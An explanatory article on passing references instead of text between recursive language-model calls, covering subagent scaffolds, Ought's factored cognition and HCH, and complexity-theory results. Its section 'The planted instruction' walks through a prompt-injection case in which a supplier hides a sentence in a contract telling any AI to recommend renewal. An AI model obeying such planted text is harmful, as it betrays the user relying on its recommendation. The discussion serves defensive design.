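# Passing References Instead of Text Between Recursive Model Calls

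## What it means to return a reference instead of an answer

A large language model can take in only a limited amount of text during one call. That text, which includes its instructions, the user's documents and whatever it has written so far, is its context. Recursion is one way around the limit. When a task is too big for one call, the model writes out a smaller one, a second call works on it in its own context, and the first call continues with the result. The delegating call is the parent, and the second call is a subagent. Both often use the same model. A subagent can delegate in turn, so a single request can grow into a tree of calls. An ordinary program called the scaffold starts each call, passes text between calls, runs tools for the models and keeps the files.

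A subagent can return its result as text, which enters the parent's context, or as a reference, a short label for a result stored elsewhere. The choice affects how large a task the tree of calls can handle and which models read text from unknown authors.

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, part of the company's manual for building on its Claude models, explains that a subagent normally starts with none of the parent's conversation in its context. The parent passes it a single text prompt, which must include every file path or earlier decision the subagent will need. Only the subagent's final message returns to the parent, so a subagent can read dozens of files to write a short report without the files entering the parent's context. By default, subagents can be nested up to three layers below the main agent, and up to 20 can run at once. Each subagent also has its own tools and permissions,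 as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains, so a developer can let a code reviewer read files but not change them.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes the same arrangement mathematically. An ordinary model is a function f from Σ* to Σ*, where Σ* is the set of all finite texts. It maps a prompt to generated text, and f is undefined where the model never stops. The recursive model built on f uses four reserved markers, one pair around a call and one pair around a return. Text inside the call markers becomes the prompt of a new context, and text inside the return markers goes back to the parent. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), which studies how models learn to work this way, the unfinished calls form a stack of frames, and the running model sees only the top frame. The parent never sees any of the subagent's work that isn't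 in its return. The recursive model as a whole is also a function from Σ* to Σ*, so every level takes text as input and returns text.

### Factored cognition and HCH

Alignment researchers drew such trees, with people in place of models, years before language models could run them. *Factored Cognition*, a tutorial page from the non-profit research group Ought, defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". In the set-up Ought described in a May 2018 talk, each question gets a workspace where one person spends perhaps 15 minutes. That person can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to somebody else in a separate workspace, so nobody sees the whole problem. To work out 351 × 5019, an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, someone can ask one colleague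 for 300 × 5019, ask others for the remaining parts, and add up the answers. Researchers hoped that machines could learn to imitate the small steps, so that any bad outcome would have to pass through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Ought called this a good starting point but far from a guarantee.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the case where the tree has no size limit. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on. A commenter under the post points out that if Hugh merely forwards every question unchanged, no copy ever does any work. The scheme does work if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. For example, if he can't prove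 a conjecture, he asks for proofs of three lemmas that would settle it. The copy given the first lemma asks for proofs of smaller lemmas, and so on until a copy can prove its lemma outright. The copies then pass their proofs back up the tree.

Another commenter asked what a finite version could do with ten levels, ten questions per person, and one day of thought each, or about 1.1 billion person-days in total. Christiano's rough guess was that such a tree could start without calculus and work its way up to general relativity, at least if its members could also use pointers, though he said most people were less optimistic. Pointers are references, and allowing them in messages distinguishes strong HCH from weak HCH, where the copies pass only bounded text.

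### Text or a label

When a subagent finishes, it can return the text of its answer or a reference to it. With a reference, the answer goes into a store (program variables, files, a database or shared memory) and the subagent sends back a label, called a pointer, a handle or a variable name depending on the source. Ought gave a simple example where returning text fails. If answers can only be a sentence or two long, nobody can delegate "Write an inspiring essay about architecture", because the essay is too long to send back, though a label for it would fit.

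Programmers have long made the same distinction. A program can pass data to a function by value, which means copying the data, or by reference, which takes a few bytes however large the data are. The risk of passing a reference is that if one part of the program changes the data, every other part holding the reference gets the changed version. If the data are immutable, meaning they can't be changed after they are created, this risk disappears and the choice between value and reference is mostly a matter of speed.

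A conventional program computes the same sum from a list whether it holds a copy or a reference. But text in a language model's context can influence everything the model writes next, while text behind a label has no influence on it until something opens the label. So even with an immutable store, the parent can behave differently depending on whether it receives the text or a reference to it.

A call that holds a reference has four options.

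1. It can pass the reference on unread, by putting the label into a prompt for another call.
2. It can open the reference in full, which brings the whole content into its own context.
3. It can open a part. Ought imagines a book stored as a chain of passages, where a reader sees the first few sentences and a label for the rest.
4. It can ask another call about the content. One sub-question might be how to approach problem #1, with the answer coming back as #2. The next might ask for the result of applying #2 to #1, and the person asking need not have read either.

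A reference often comes with some information about what it points to. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps a user's long prompt in a program variable and gives the top-level model a "symbolic handle" to it. At first the model sees only details such as the prompt's length, a short prefix, and how to access its parts. The prefix already shows the model some of the prompt's text.

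A reference can also stand for a stored agent, including everything it has read and concluded so far. When most kinds of Claude subagent finish, the parent receives the final message as text, along with an agent ID that serves as a reference to the subagent. The parent can use that ID to resume the subagent with its full history.

### Three hundred supplier contracts

Suppose a company wants to compare its 300 supplier contracts and decide which to renew. Each contract is about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words, so together they come to about 6 million tokens. The parent gives each contract to a separate subagent, which reads it and marks the clauses on price, delivery and termination.

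If every subagent returns a 200-word summary, the parent gets about 267 tokens from each. If every subagent returns the full marked-up contract, the parent gets all 6 million tokens. If the subagents store the marked-up contracts and return labels, the parent gets 6,000 tokens, assuming, generously, that a label with a note of the contract's length takes 20.

| Each subagent returns | Tokens reaching the parent | Suppliers' own words in the parent's context |
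|---|---|---|
| A 200-word summary | about 80,000 | Whatever the subagents quote or repeat |
| The full text | 6,000,000 | All of them |
| A reference | about 6,000 | None until the parent opens something |

The full text of the contracts is too long to use, at 6 million tokens. Anthropic lets developers choose the length at which a subagent's context is compacted, or summarized to make room, and the highest setting is 1 million tokens.

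Systems like this one use summaries because they fit in the parent's context, but each subagent has to choose what to include before anyone has seen the other 299 contracts. Suppose the parent finds halfway through that suppliers differ in who pays for late shipments, and that 40 summaries omit this. The system then has to reread those 40 contracts, which takes 800,000 tokens. If the subagents had returned references, the parent could open only the delivery clauses, which would take 12,000 tokens at 300 tokens a clause.

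References keep text out of the parent's context, but in all three cases the subagents still read the full 6 million tokens once between them. Anything the parent opens afterwards adds to that total, and opening five whole contracts adds 100,000 tokens, more than all the summaries put together. Some jobs require much more reading, however short the labels are. Checking every contract against every other for conflicting terms means comparing 44,850 pairs. A parent that holds labels can have the scaffold hand each pair to a fresh subagent without reading either contract itself, but at 40,000 tokens a pair, the subagents would read about 1.8 billion tokens.

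### The planted instruction

Suppose the supplier behind contract 212 has slipped in a sentence telling any AI system that processes the file to recommend renewal. The contract is untrusted text because someone other than the user or the operator wrote it. Prompt injection happens when a model treats untrusted text as an instruction.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a close parallel. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the system. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which data from a web form could run as a command, and programmers fixed it by making the database engine keep commands and data apart. David C argues that a language model has no such separation because it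 predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix of that kind, so it makes sense to limit what a model can do after a successful injection. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. In the contracts example, suppliers are outsiders whose text can affect the system wherever a model opens it.

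Subagent 212 opens the contract in every version of the example, so the sentence can always steer it. In the full-text version, the sentence also enters the parent's context, alongside the user's request. The parent makes the recommendation and may also be allowed to send the renewal letters.

When subagents return summaries, the sentence reaches the parent only if subagent 212 repeats it. This gives some protection, but a subagent fooled by the sentence can still write a glowing summary or repeat the instruction. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, tries to catch repeated instructions by scanning every subagent's report before the parent reads it, because files and web pages "can carry instructions aimed at the main conversation". The scan flags some suspicious patterns but deletes nothing, and Anthropic warns that it does not replace restricting what a subagent can access.

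With references, the parent receives a label for contract 212 and none of the supplier's words, provided that the label doesn't contain any, such as a file name the supplier chose or a preview of the contract's first lines. The sentence stays in the store. If the parent later opens contract 212 in full to check a price, the sentence enters its context and can influence how it uses its permissions. If the parent instead sends the label to a subagent that can only read and report, the sentence reaches a model that can do much less with it.

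Passing references therefore raises two questions. What can a tree of calls, each with a limited context, compute by passing references that it could not compute by passing only text? And who now reads the untrusted text, when, and with what permissions?

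## How references work in factored cognition

Ought arrived at references by starting from simpler schemes and asking what they couldn't do. Its taxonomy of amplification methods, which mostly reviews Paul Christiano's work, covers the schemes in order. Amplification here means combining many short stretches of work to get a better answer than any one stretch could give. In the taxonomy's notation, H is a human worker with 15 minutes, x is the task, and f(x, n) is a procedure that solves x with at most n calls to H.

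The simplest procedure hands the task to one worker and returns whatever comes back:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what a person can solve in 15 minutes. Iteration hands the same task to a series of workers, each of whom also sees the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer. With three calls, it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts first, from nothing, with two calls still to come. The next worker improves on that attempt, and the outermost worker finishes it. This lets work continue as long as calls remain, but each worker can pass on only as many notes as the next has time to read.

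With recursion, a worker can call on other workers while solving the task:

f(x, n) = H(x, H with a limit of n)

The second argument stands for the helpers, who can make n calls in total. Without the limit, the setup is HCH. Ought wanted to build real systems, so it needed the finite version, and it hoped for a guarantee that, roughly, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work is enough.

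A human worker with 15 minutes can't wait a week for others to answer a sub-question. Ought's preferred solution was to pause the worker's time limit and, when the answer arrives, let a different person continue from the first person's notes. One "worker" may therefore be several people who share a page of notes.

### Sorting a list that nobody can read

Even with recursion, workers who exchange only text can't sort a list of a million elements. The worker at the top has to receive the whole list before dividing it, and nobody can read it in 15 minutes. Ought added references for this reason.

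Factored cognition writes references as nested messages. When a worker puts square brackets around part of a question, that part becomes a separate message. For example, if a worker writes "Sort [a list with [plum] first and [pear, fig, apple] after it]", the next worker sees only "Sort #1." That worker can use #1 in a sub-question, which gives another worker only the label, or expand it to see "a list with #2 first and #3 after it". Expanding a reference shows only one layer, so the worker still can't see the plum.

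A worker could sort a million elements this way with four sub-questions, without opening anything.

| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are the two halves of #1? | #2 and #3 |
| What is #2 in sorted order? | #4 |
| What is #3 in sorted order? | #5 |
| What do #4 and #5 give when merged in order? | #6 |

The worker replies with #6. Whoever has to sort #2 asks the same four questions about a list half as long, and so on down to lists with one element, which need no sorting.

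The worker who merges the lists expands #4 and #5 by one layer and finds "a list with #7 first and #8 after it" and "a list with #9 first and #10 after it". The worker then asks whether #7 or #9 comes earlier and opens the answer. If #7 comes earlier, the worker asks somebody to merge #8 with #5, gets back the label #11, and replies "a list with #7 first and #11 after it". The worker reads a few dozen words, however long the lists are. Only the people who compare two elements need to look at the elements themselves.

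Text works the same way. If a book is stored as a linked list, where each passage comes with a reference to the next, a worker can add to a running summary and pass it to the next worker with the reference to the rest of the book. Linked lists are inefficient for looking things up, though, because reaching page 400 requires opening the 399 pages before it. In a tree where each node holds ten references, a worker can reach any of a thousand pages in three steps from the top.

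Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line prototype, put this into practice. Its user can ask a sub-question, write on a scratchpad, unlock a reference or reply. Answers to sub-questions are returned as locked references by default, and the user must choose to unlock one to read it. Patchwork also evaluates lazily, putting off work until someone needs the result. A user can ask one question, put the label of its unfinished answer into a second question, put the second answer's label into a third, and wait only when unlocking the third answer.

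This convenience causes a problem when a sub-question can't be answered. The next question can become "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?", and the person who wrote it won't know because they never looked at the answer. Ought considered giving every sub-question two possible continuations, one for success and one for failure, but Patchwork doesn't have them.

### References to agents

In the sorting example, each helper disappears after replying, so a parent with a follow-up question would have to start again with a new helper that has none of the earlier context.

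Ought solved this by making agent creation and messaging separate steps. Creating an agent returns a reference, @1, to an agent that hasn't seen anything yet. Sending a question to @1 returns an answer and a second reference, @2, to the agent as it is after that exchange. Sending a follow-up to @2 returns another answer and @3. The earlier references still work and still refer to the earlier states. A parent could have an agent read a supplier's contract, ask it about prices, then go back to the state just after the reading and ask about delivery. The question about prices couldn't influence the answer about delivery, because the agent would have no memory of it.

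A message can also contain references to agents. In one of Christiano's examples, a worker has to find the smallest element of a list according to a particular agent. The worker receives both the list and the agent as labels, and can send the agent pairs of elements to compare without knowing how it decides.

Christiano assumed that the agent was software, so the system could keep a copy of it from before and after every message. Because people can't be copied, Ought's version for human workers uses the notes in the workspace in place of the agent's state, and different people may answer different messages sent to the same reference. Anything the earlier person knew but didn't write down is lost.

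Ought credits this kind of dialogue to Christiano's post *Strong HCH*, but sources use the term "strong HCH" somewhat differently. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes strong HCH from weak HCH only by whether messages can contain references. A reference can lead to any amount of text, which may itself contain references, so the tree can in theory solve a much larger set of problems. Ought's account puts more emphasis on agents that a parent can consult again. Other explanations of Christiano's research give the copies a shared external memory that all of them can read and write.

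One objection to agents that a parent can consult again is that the parent may stop splitting up questions. The plan behind HCH was to train a series of models, each learning to imitate a person who has the previous model's help. Once that model is more capable than the person, the person might find it easier to keep asking the same copy to continue than to divide the question. The person would then be supervising one long train of thought by one model, and the case for trusting many small steps that people had endorsed would no longer apply. Telling the person not to do this would improve security but give up some capability, so strong HCH looks like a tradeoff rather than a strict improvement on weak HCH. A tight limit on how much of its own history an agent can see would help, since a long conversation would soon have to be divided up anyway.

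### Operations and budgets

Christiano's fullest design for such a system goes by the name meta-execution. Its basic object is a message, made of text and references to other messages or to agents. An agent working on a message has four operations:

- look at a part of the tree that isn't visible yet, by naming the reference to open
- spawn a new agent, which gives back a reference to it
- send a message to an agent and see the reply
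- reply to whoever started the computation, which ends it

The overall result is also a message at first, and most of its content may be behind references, so the surrounding program has to convert it into a usable form. Christiano's program does this by asking more questions. It asks for the first character of the output and a reference to the rest, then for the character's numerical code, then whether that number is zero or whether it is odd, until every question has a yes-or-no answer.

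Every agent also has a budget of operations. The first agent might start with a billion, and looking at something or sending a message uses one. An agent that sends a message must attach part of its own budget, and the recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. Suppose an agent with 1,000 operations sends a question with 400 attached. If the recipient returns 150, the agent has 749 left, because sending the message used one. An agent with nothing left must reply at once, though it can reply with an error message to explain the overrun and ask for more.

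Budgets also limit the Hugh who forwards every question unchanged. Each forward uses an operation, so the chain of copies has to end, even if it produces no useful answer. Patchwork had no budgets, and it needed a special check to stop its automation from looping forever.

### Why stored content never changes

In Christiano's design, messages and agents are both immutable. An agent that asks for the list [purple] in sorted order gets back a reference to a new list, [black], and [purple] stays as it was. Many programmers prefer immutable data because it makes bugs easier to find. Christiano and Ought chose it because there are limits to what one can reasonably ask of a worker who sees only a tiny part of a large task.

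Ought can state such a worker's whole job in a sentence: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." People have a fair idea of what makes an answer accurate and helpful, but no comparable idea of when to alter data that strangers are using. Conventional programs alter shared data all the time, but each has its own conventions about which parts may change which data. The programmer who knows those conventions can see the whole program, but workers in factored cognition can't.

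Suppose all the workers comparing supplier contracts share one list of suppliers, and anyone can change it. One worker, asked for the earliest delivery date, sorts the list by date to find it. Another is checking prices and is halfway down the same list in alphabetical order, so after the sort they miss some suppliers and check others twice, even though both workers acted sensibly. When nobody can change the list, a worker can affect the rest of the tree only by replying to whoever asked the question, the only one who knows why it came up.

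Christiano accepted that many other models of computation would be just as powerful. But he thought any rules about changing shared data would have to be built into the agent from the start, because the system would have nothing else to learn them from. He knew of no alternative as simple as immutability and invited readers to suggest one.

This is why it matters which version of strong HCH someone has in mind. The version with shared memory offers an attractive explanation of how copies of a person who doesn't know calculus could design a rocket. They would build up knowledge in the memory over a very long time, each contributing a small step to a process that none of them understands, like ants in a colony. But an immutable store can also hold accumulated knowledge. A worker who improves a textbook creates a new version with a new reference, and other workers get the new version when somebody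 passes them that reference. With shared memory, nobody has to pass it on, so both discoveries and mistakes can reach workers who have no connection with the person who made them. An argument for trusting strong HCH because all influence runs through questions and replies therefore applies only to the immutable version.

### Changes that Ought allowed

A system that deals with the outside world can't treat everything as immutable. Ought thought it was probably fine to treat Google or Wikipedia results that way, since they change slowly compared with the time a task takes. But once the system has sent a user a message, it can't return to the moment before and try another, as it could with @2.

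For these cases Ought proposed a reference that works only once. For example, &1 could refer to the user. Nobody can copy &1, and a worker who passes it to a sub-call no longer has it. Sending the user a message uses it up, and the user's response comes with a new reference, &2. Exactly one worker can talk to the user at any moment, so two workers can't carry on conflicting conversations.

Another option is to have no worker interact with the user directly. The system puts everything the user has said so far behind one reference and runs the tree of workers to decide what to say next. After the user replies, it runs the tree again with the longer record behind the reference. Workers who open the record may now answer differently. This is tidy but wasteful, because the whole tree has to run for every message.

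Editable workspaces reduce the waste, and Ought also wanted them so that workers could correct wrong answers. In the basic scheme, a workspace closes once its worker replies, and the parent builds on any mistake in the reply. Ought therefore considered keeping every workspace open. Each begins with an empty answer, and workers take turns making a small improvement or passing. If an answer changes, the system updates the parent's workspace and marks it as stale so that someone looks at it again. Rewording a sub-question or giving it a larger budget also makes the workspace below it stale. New messages from the user count as edits too, and only the work that depends on them needs redoing.

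When data change under this scheme, the system tracks which work relied on the old version and sends it back for review. Someone or something other than the workers must still choose which stale workspace comes next, since each worker sees only one. Cycling through all the workspaces repeatedly might be enough in theory, but it could be very slow.

Edits may not be necessary. The notes for Patchwork suggest asking the corrected question as a new one, with a reference to the earlier computation so that the new workers can reuse whatever was sound. Ought left the choice open and said it would reconsider real edits if this approach proved too clumsy.

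### Reusing answers

A worker who never opened #1 would have replied the same way whatever it contained. A system can therefore cache the worker's action along with the visible text of the workspace, and repeat that action whenever the same visible text appears again, even if the labels refer to different content.

Sorting a list of a million elements by the method above takes about 20 million merging steps, which would take 5 million hours at 15 minutes each. But a worker who merges two lists sees nearly the same page every time: two labels for the first elements, two labels for the rest, and a statement of which element comes earlier. A person has to handle each variant of that page only once, including the ones where a list has run out, and the system can do the other steps by itself. If the elements are numbers stored digit by digit, even the comparisons reduce to a small set of cases,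 since there are only 100 pairs of digits.

Ought (2018) demonstrated this with Affable, the successor to Patchwork. Derek Elkins, who wrote Affable, used question-answering to carry out the rules of the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. Elkins answered questions about what two short expressions evaluate to. Affable could then use the saved actions to evaluate every other expression without human help, including ones that raise numbers to powers and ones that run forever. Elkins confirmed this by exporting the saved actions as ordinary program code and reading it.

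All of this assumes, as Patchwork does explicitly, that a worker who sees the same page twice will do the same thing both times. That is only roughly true of people, and it is false of a language model whose output is partly random. Caching also preserves bad decisions along with good ones. A reply that a worker would give whatever the content can still be wrong for some content, so one careless merge could spoil millions of others.

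Displaying a workspace's remaining budget also makes otherwise identical pages differ, so the system has to ask a person again. One remedy is to show the budget only to the nearest power of ten. Another is to put the budget behind a reference, so that workers who need it can ask about it and others can ignore it.

### Inspecting the whole tree

In a tree of calls, every worker may answer its sub-question well, yet the answers together may fail to address the original task. Ought proposed a command, which it called reflection, that turns the whole tree of workspaces into stored data and returns a reference to it. A worker can pass the reference to new subagents and ask them to look for errors, and they can explore the tree a little at a time, as they would a book.

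If the stored tree includes the workspaces above the current one, reflection can also replace some questions to the parent. For example, a worker unsure whether to answer in miles or kilometres can have somebody look up what the parent needed the answer for.

Ought was unsure how well this would work. Understanding a very large computation is a hard problem, and the inspectors would have to solve it in small pieces, just like the workers they are checking. A system that needs this checking may therefore be unable to do it well.

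Patchwork has a limited form of reflection. Each answer comes with a reference to the workspace that produced it, so a user can follow how the work developed. But the record leaves out which references a worker unlocked, so the user can see what the worker asked and answered but not what the worker had read beforehand. This missing information is probably the most useful for tracing a bad answer to the text that caused it.

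### What became of Mosaic

Ought tested factored cognition on groups of people with a web app called Mosaic, which Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built. When Ought (2018) described it that July, users could create and edit trees of questions with references, but the app had no automation and couldn't divide work among several people. Ought already suspected it should have worked out the concepts in something simpler, like Patchwork, before building Mosaic, and expected to rewrite large parts of the app.

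By December, Mosaic could assign work automatically and limit the time or the number of characters in each workspace. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that the rush was making the work harder than necessary, and that it would be better to limit how much people could read and write instead, perhaps to 400 characters for each.

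The sessions provide little evidence about references in particular. In early trials, Ought asked people not to open too many references, then dropped the rule to make taking part simpler. It didn't report any comparison between groups with and without references. Ought called the sessions exploratory and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In March 2019 Ought switched its participants from producing answers to judging finished ones. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that doing any interesting task in small pieces had needed extremely large trees. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a longer text, and could pass sub-questions to other judges. These trees also grew large. One ran for over two months, with 22 people working on 195 assignments, and never reached an answer.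 Mosaic didn't suit the new experiments, and Ought began work on a more flexible replacement, Mosaic2.

The experiments stopped at the end of the year. By then Ought had turned to Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters (Ought, 2020). Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company, that most of the staff had moved there, and that Ought would do very little for the next few years. Mosaic's code is still public on Ought's GitHub page, described as "A web app for recursive question-answering with pointers".

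## What references add to computational power

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. Five of its classes matter here:

- P: problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows like some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³
- PSPACE: problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes
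- EXP: problems a computer can solve in exponential time, at most 2 raised to some polynomial in n
- NEXP: problems where exponential time is enough to check a proof that the answer is yes, though finding the proof may take longer
- R: the decidable problems, which some program always answers correctly after a finite time

Each class contains the ones before it. Sorting is in P, and deciding which player can force a win in Go on boards of any size is among the hardest problems in EXP.

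Alignment researchers have used these classes to compare ways of training AI on human feedback. In the original paper on debate, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and asked which problems it could solve by judging a debate between two perfect debaters. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger analyzed several other proposals in the same way, including weak and strong HCH.

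### Perfect models and limited humans

Hubinger assumes a human, H, who can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. The model, M, has unlimited computational power, and consulting it takes H only the time needed to write the question and read the answer. A training proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer on every input. H only needs to know that the model is optimal, and doesn't have to be able to check the answer.

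The training plan for HCH is called imitative amplification. If M(a | q) is the probability that M gives to answer a for question q, and H(q, M) is H's answer with M's help, the training loss is

L = −E[log M(H(q, M) | q)]

This is smallest when M puts all its probability on H's answer, so an optimal model satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) for every question. Each call to M then gives the same result as calling another copy of H, so the whole computation is an HCH tree. We still need to find instructions for H that make the tree compute the right answer.

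The instructions in Hubinger's proofs have H simulate a Turing machine, a very simple computer with a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determines what the machine writes there, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it enters an "accept" or "reject" state. Any ordinary program can run on such a machine, so a tree whose members can each carry out one step can run any program, provided they can pass the tape along.

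### Passing the tape as text

In the first strategy for weak HCH, each question contains the original problem, the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and the text of the tape on either side. The copy of H that receives the question carries out one step. If the machine has stopped, H replies "accept" or "reject". Otherwise H asks M the same question with the state, symbol, and tape updated, and repeats M's answer. The last copy of H is right because it sees the machine stop, and each earlier copy is right because it repeats the next copy's answer.

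H can read and write only a polynomial amount of text, so the strategy works for machines whose tape stays polynomial in length. These are exactly the machines that define PSPACE.

A commenter pointed out that text can do better. Nobody has to send the tape if people can ask about one cell of it. An exponential-time machine might run for 2ⁿ steps and use as many cells, but the number 2ⁿ takes only n + 1 binary digits to write down. Hubinger replied that a similar proof was already on the way, and published it on 22 July 2020. It uses two kinds of question:

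1. What are the machine's state and the symbol under its head at step i? H asks for both at step i − 1, along with the symbols one cell to the left and right. The rules then give the new state and show which of the three cells the head is now over.
2. What symbol is j cells from the head at step i? H asks for the state and the symbol under the head at step i − 1 and works out how far the head then moved, h, which is −1, 0 or 1. H then asks which symbol was j + h cells from the head at step i − 1. If j + h is 0, this is the cell the machine has just written to, and H can get the symbol from the rules.

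At step 0, H answers from the starting tape. To solve the original problem, H calculates a number of steps by which the machine must have stopped and asks for its state at that step. All the questions are short, so weak HCH accesses EXP.

### Passing the tape by reference

For strong HCH, Hubinger returns to the first strategy and replaces the text on either side of the head with references. Each reference points to a linked list that starts next to the head and runs outwards.

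Suppose a copy of H receives state A, #1 for the left side, a 0 under the head, and #2 for the right side. The rule for state A and symbol 0 is to write 1, move right and enter state B. The copy opens one layer of #2 and finds "a 1 first and #3 after it". Its question to the next copy then contains:

- state B
- [a 1 first and #1 after it] for the left side
- a 1 under the head
- #3 for the right side

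The question stays the same length however long the tape grows, and the work for each step is also constant, apart from copying out the original problem. Hubinger describes doubly linked lists, which can be followed in both directions, but one-way lists are enough because no step has to follow a list back towards the head. One-way lists also suit an immutable store, since each step adds a cell in front of an old list without changing it.

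With no limit on the tape, the strategy works for every machine that stops, so strong HCH accesses R. It fails for a machine that runs forever, because every copy of H would wait to repeat the next copy's answer. A model that always replied "accept" would then satisfy M(q) = H(q, M), and so would one that always replied "reject".

The follow-up also corrected the results for two other proposals, which gives this list:

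| Class | Proposal | What the training involves |
|---|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning | The model copies a human who works alone |
| PSPACE | Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge |
| EXP | Imitative amplification with weak HCH | The model copies a human who can consult it, by text |
| EXP | Approval-based amplification | A human who can consult the model scores its answers |
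| EXP | Recursive reward modelling | The model earns reward from a second model, which learns from a human with AI help |
| EXP | Market making | One model predicts what a human will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question each other, and must answer without seeing their earlier answers |
| R | Imitative amplification with strong HCH | As with weak HCH, but messages can contain references |
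| R | Market making with references | As with market making, but arguments can contain references |

Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach EXP because H can score an answer by how close it is to the one H would have given under imitative amplification, which makes the training target the same.

Market making needs a different proof because it has H judge arguments. With references, H listens to only two kinds of argument. One claims that the machine's next step ends in "accept" or "reject". The other shows the position after the next step and what the model predicts from there. H can check a single step, so an adversary can exploit any wrong prediction, starting with the last step and working backwards.

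### Recursion with a limited context

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, by Chenxiao Yang, Nathan Srebro and Zhiyuan Li, gives similar results for language models that return text. Here, each context can hold at most S tokens, including the input. TIME(T) is the set of problems a computer can solve in time proportional to T, and SPACE(T) is the set it can solve in memory proportional to T. O(S) means at most a constant multiple of S.

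| How the model works | What it can solve | If S is polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|
| In one growing sequence, without calls | At least TIME(S), at most roughly TIME(S²) | P |
| With calls nested to a constant depth | SPACE(S) | PSPACE |
| With calls nested to any depth | TIME(2^O(S)) | EXP |

The proof for unlimited depth uses the same trick as Hubinger's follow-up. Each context holds the input, a time step number and a tape position. For a machine that runs T steps, the two numbers take up only about log T tokens.

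Constant depth gives much less power because all the unfinished contexts together take up only a constant multiple of S, and an ordinary computer could run the whole system in that much memory. A model that works in a single sequence and periodically summarizes it can already solve everything in SPACE(S), so shallow recursion adds no computational power. Claude's subagents, with their default limit of three layers, would fall into this row if they passed only text.

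Yang, Srebro and Li also consider more elaborate scaffolds, which can combine several models, call tools and start new runs of themselves. If each run stores at most L symbols, and the models and tools take at most exponential time in L, the system can solve only problems in TIME(2^O(L)). The simple model with call and return markers can already solve every problem in that class.

This limit is consistent with the result for strong HCH, because that theorem treats each tool as a fixed function from text to text, while what a store returns for a label depends on what was put there earlier. The theorems also assume that the whole input fits into a context. As Yang, Srebro and Li note, recursion doesn't help a model find a sentence in an input too long to read unless the model has another way to retrieve the right part, which references can provide.

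### Why text has a ceiling

Hubinger's proofs give only a lower bound on each proposal's computational power. For text, a counting argument that is in neither of Hubinger's posts also gives the upper bound.

If a message can hold at most p bits, there are 2^(p+1) − 1 possible messages, counting the empty one, so the copies of H can face at most that many different questions. If H always answers the same question the same way, a computer can run the tree using a table with one row per question, working out each row only once. This takes at most 2^(p+1) times the work on one question. When p and H's work are both polynomial in n, the total is exponential time, so a weak HCH tree that finishes can solve exactly the problems in EXP.

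Nesting calls more deeply can't raise the limit on computational power. Any chain of more than 2^(p+1) nested calls must repeat a question, and a call that must first answer its own question never returns.

References avoid the ceiling because the same message can specify different tasks. "Sort #1" specifies a different task for each list that #1 could stand for. The number of possible lists is unlimited, so no table with one row per message could hold all the answers.

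References avoid the exponential-time ceiling only if their labels are local. In Ought's scheme, #1 means whatever the scaffold has assigned to it in that workspace, and the scaffold keeps track of the real addresses, which can be as long as necessary. Suppose instead that every stored item had a permanent global name short enough to fit in a message. In an immutable store, a message containing such names would always stand for the same question, so there would again be fewer than 2^(p+1) questions and the ceiling would return. If workers could overwrite items, the same message could stand for different questions at different times. The system would then have an exponential amount of memory, which may be more powerful than exponential time but still falls far short of R.

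Irving similarly observes that, in a version of debate with pointers into an unlimited table, the pointers need an arbitrary number of bits, so a judge with limited time can't be shown one directly. Real agent systems mostly use global names, such as file paths and agent IDs, so the ceiling formally applies to them. They will never reach it, because 128-bit identifiers can distinguish about 3.4 × 10³⁸ items, far more than any disk can hold.

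*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar dividing line for tool use in models that keep a fixed number of bits of internal state. A model with B bits can be in at most 2^B states. A tool with finite memory adds very little, because a model with slightly more internal state could do the same job without it. An unlimited tape makes the model as powerful as any Turing machine, even though the model can only read the current cell, write to it, or move one cell left or right. The model never has to name a distant cell, so a small set of short commands is enough to reach any amount of data.

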